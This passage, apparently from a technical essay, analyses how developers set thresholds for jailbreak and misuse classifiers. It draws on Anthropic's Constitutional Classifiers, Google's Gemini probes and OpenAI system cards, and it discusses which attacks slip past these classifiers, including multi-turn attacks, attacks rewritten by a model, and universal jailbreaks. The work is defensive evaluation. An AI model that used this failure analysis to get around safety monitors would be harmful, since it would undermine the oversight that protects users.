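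The plug-in threshold of 0.34 misses 5% of the sampled attacks, so its false-positive rate is roughly what the developer could achieve with unlimited labelled attacks. It blocks nine of 10,000 legitimate requests, or 0.09%. The classifier is only just good enough for a 0.1% limit, and the developer would need an impractical number of labels to meet it. About 1,000 labelled attacks would probably be enough for a 0.2% limit, but no number would be enough for a 0.03% limit, which would require a better classifier.

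A slightly better classifier can block far fewer legitimate requests. In the bell-curve model, raising the mean attack score from 4.74 to 5.05 gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% at a 97.5% block rate. Averaging two classifiers that make different mistakes can also lower the false-positive rate. If each has a mean attack score of 4.74 and their scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each class, the average blocks only about 0.02% of legitimate requests at the same block rate. Cunningham and colleagues averaged a probe with a small external classifier and found that, at the same refusal rate, fewer attacks succeeded than against either alone. Combining two external classifiers, whose scores were more strongly correlated, helped less. They chose the averaging weights on the test set, which makes the gain look larger than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

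People can also review flagged requests before the system refuses them. In the first example, they would read 1,095 requests per million. At two minutes each, that would take about 37 hours, or 23 minutes for each attack found. If the reviewers mistakenly release 5% of the attacks they see, the block rate falls from 95% to about 90%, so the threshold has to allow for their mistakes as well as the classifier's. Review is also too slow for a live conversation, but more practical for decisions such as account bans.

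Developers can also reduce the harm that false positives do. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards cause friction for legitimate users, and lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. It also reserves its most sensitive capabilities for trusted defenders. A developer with a programme for trusted users could set a higher threshold for those whose identity and purpose it has checked, provided that attackers can't easily join.

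The last resort is to change the target. Tong and colleagues say that a user with too few examples must raise either α or δ. Here, the developer might accept a certified block rate of 91.7% and use a threshold of 0.34. An attacker who makes two independent attempts could then have a 16% chance of success, compared with 9.8% at a 95% block rate, so the developer should check whether this still meets the security goal. If the developer chooses the new target after looking at the results, they also need a fresh calibration set.

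### Three rules applied to the same classifiers

A developer can fix the block rate, fix the false-positive rate, or minimise a weighted sum of the missed-attack and false-positive rates. The table below shows the results of all three rules, assuming unlimited data, for the classifier above and for a weaker one whose attack scores have a mean of 3. The weights are 5 for the missed-attack rate and 50 for the false-positive rate, as in Google's work on probes.

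| Rule | Stronger classifier: block rate | False-positive rate | Weaker classifier: block rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the false-positive rate at 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% | 46% | 0.1% |
| Minimise the weighted error | 97% | 0.2% | 77% | 1.2% |
| Fix the block rate at 95% | 95% | 0.1% | 95% | 8.8% |

If the developer fixes the false-positive rate, users notice no difference between the two classifiers, but the weaker one misses more than half of attacks, which the developer will discover only by testing on attacks. If the developer fixes the block rate instead, the weaker classifier blocks more legitimate requests, and users will complain. Minimising the weighted error splits the weaker classifier's extra errors between missed attacks and blocked legitimate requests, and guarantees neither rate.

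### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic mainly fixes the false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues describe four systems. In the first three, they set the threshold for refusing an exchange so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, and that threshold determined the block rate.

The third system is a cascade, and its developers chose the first-stage threshold the other way round, to flag the vast majority of examples in internal red-teaming data. This makes sense because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, whereas a legitimate request that it flags only uses some extra computation. However, "the vast majority" comes without a number or a confidence level, so it is not a certified rate, and it applies only to attacks like those in the internal data.

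That cascade sent about 10% of traffic to its second stage. In the final production system, a probe screens traffic first and sends about 5.5% to the second stage, and the system as a whole flags 0.05%. Of a million queries, the second stage examines about 55,000 and the system refuses about 500.

The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the results. It is a flag rate, the share of all queries, including attacks, that the system would refuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the paper for a wider audience, calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. If there were 100 attacks per million queries and the system flagged 95 of them, about 405 of the 500 flags would be false, and the false-positive rate would be 0.04%. The flag rate is therefore a useful upper limit on the false-positive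 rate, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the system would miss.

Cunningham and colleagues report in their summary that refusals fell by 87% from the original system's 0.38%. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the fall from that rate is about 32%.

The main evidence on robustness is how often red-teamers found a high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that works on more than five of the eight forbidden questions. The intervals in the table are additional calculations that treat the queries as independent.

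| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

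The production system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the system were exactly as vulnerable as the last generation, there would still be about a 15% chance of red-teamers finding at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities in its share of the queries. The real uncertainty is larger, because one person's queries depend on each other and the bounties and questions changed between systems. Red-teamers can also miss vulnerabilities that a more determined attacker would find. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

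A system could also miss many individual attacks and still have a vulnerability rate near zero, because most red-team queries are steps in a search for a working method, and a single answer that gets through doesn't count as a high-risk vulnerability. The paper comes closer to a missed-attack rate in its tests on about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges, where the best single probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. If that is a share of all 7,000 exchanges and they were independent, that result would be more than enough to certify a 95% block rate for attacks of that kind. But a limited number of red-teamers wrote the exchanges, so the effective sample is smaller.

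Anthropic reports that its first-generation classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, which it describes as blocking 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Refusals of harmless queries rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million.

A low overall refusal rate can also hide a high rate for a small group of users. Cunningham and colleagues mention that their probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did. If one request in 200 comes from a working biologist, a system could block 5% of those requests and still flag only 0.05% of all requests, because the biologists' blocked requests add just 0.025 percentage points to the overall rate.

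### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues measure false positives separately on ordinary traffic and on what they call hard negatives, which are legitimate security requests that resemble attacks. They choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false positives on hard negatives and 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic. They explain that the classifier should almost never block ordinary prompts but may occasionally block a hard negative.

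The weights make one percentage point of false positives ten times as bad as one percentage point of missed attacks, so the trade-off between individual requests depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, one percentage point of missed attacks is one attack per million requests, while one percentage point of false positives is about 10,000 blocked requests. A missed attack then counts as much as about 1,000 blocked ordinary requests. If one request in 100 were an attack, a missed attack would count as much as only about ten. A developer who uses these weights for a service with a different base rate is therefore making a different trade-off.

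In an earlier version of the work, the researchers gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. The table gives the results for their selected probe with both weights, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. Flash returns only a verdict, so the weights don't affect it.

| Test set | Probe, weight 5 | Probe, weight 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
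|---|---|---|---|
| *Legitimate requests blocked* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Hard negatives, single prompts | 6.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% |
| Hard negatives, conversations | 11.5% | 1.6% | 19.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 3.0% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 39.4% | 13.5% |
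| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | 42.5% | 69.6% | 20.7% |

Raising the weight roughly halved the misses on short attacks and roughly tripled the false positives on ordinary short prompts. With the higher weight, the probe still blocks single hard negatives at about ten times the rate of ordinary short prompts, so much of the burden falls on security professionals.

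The test sets deliberately differ from the validation data used to set the threshold, and the miss rate at that threshold ranges from 2.4% to 42.5%. Kramár and colleagues summarise the selected probe's results as a weighted test error of 2.64%, which would be badly misleading if read as a missed-attack rate.

The work succeeded most on long prompts. A standard attention probe, which takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, missed 88% of long attacks after training on short prompts. The selected probe averages within short windows and takes the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the signal. It missed 3%, also without training on long prompts. Training on long prompts gave a similar result but cost 22 times as much.

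None of these figures is a certified block rate. The reported percentages are consistent with 37 misses among 431 short attacks. That count gives a 95% upper bound of about 11% on the miss rate, so the certified block rate for similar attacks would be about 89%. The researchers also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. To certify a block rate, a developer would have to account for choosing among 100 candidates or certify the chosen probe on fresh attacks.

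Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. The last row of the table only partly measures such attacks, despite the test set's name, "adaptive red teaming", because the attacking model has one try at each rewrite and gets no feedback. An earlier version allowed ten rounds with feedback, but these did no better than repeating the first round independently. That result comes from one automated attacker, and a skilled person might learn much more from feedback.

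They also tested a cascade that uses the probe's decision when its score is very low or very high and sends the remaining prompts to a language model. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either classifier alone. But the researchers plotted costs and errors by trying many thresholds on the test data, and the error bars overlap widely. The cascade also lets through any attack that the probe scores very low, without a second check.

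### Figures in system cards

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish when they release a model, contain many percentages that look like block rates but measure something else.

OpenAI says the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. This compares the amounts blocked, so it doesn't give a block rate or a false-positive rate. If both sets of safeguards faced the same activity, a tenfold increase would mean the old ones blocked at most 10% of it. More likely, the new safeguards block a wider range of requests, which would fit OpenAI's warning about friction for legitimate users.

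OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of jailbreak prompts the model refuses, with 95% confidence intervals. Half of the prompts come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to generate training data, which makes the test more informative about new attacks. A second test lets attackers adapt over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. Both tests measure the model's own refusals without OpenAI's production classifiers, so a developer can't use them to judge a classifier's threshold.

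The same card reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share of successful attacks fell by a factor of 18. The test attacks come from OpenAI's automated red-teaming programme, which also supplies attacks for training. The improvement may therefore be smaller against attackers who use different methods.

An older card did give a figure for a classifier. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on OpenAI's safeguards for that product, says OpenAI reported that its misuse monitor caught 84% of attacks in one test set and that the model's own training stopped 88% and 97% in two others. Multiplying the miss rates would not give a valid combined figure, because the percentages come from different test sets and the two defences may miss the same attacks. The 84% also means little without the number of attacks tested. If the monitor caught 42 of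 50, the 95% confidence interval would be 71% to 93%. If it caught 840 of 1,000, the interval would be 82% to 86%.
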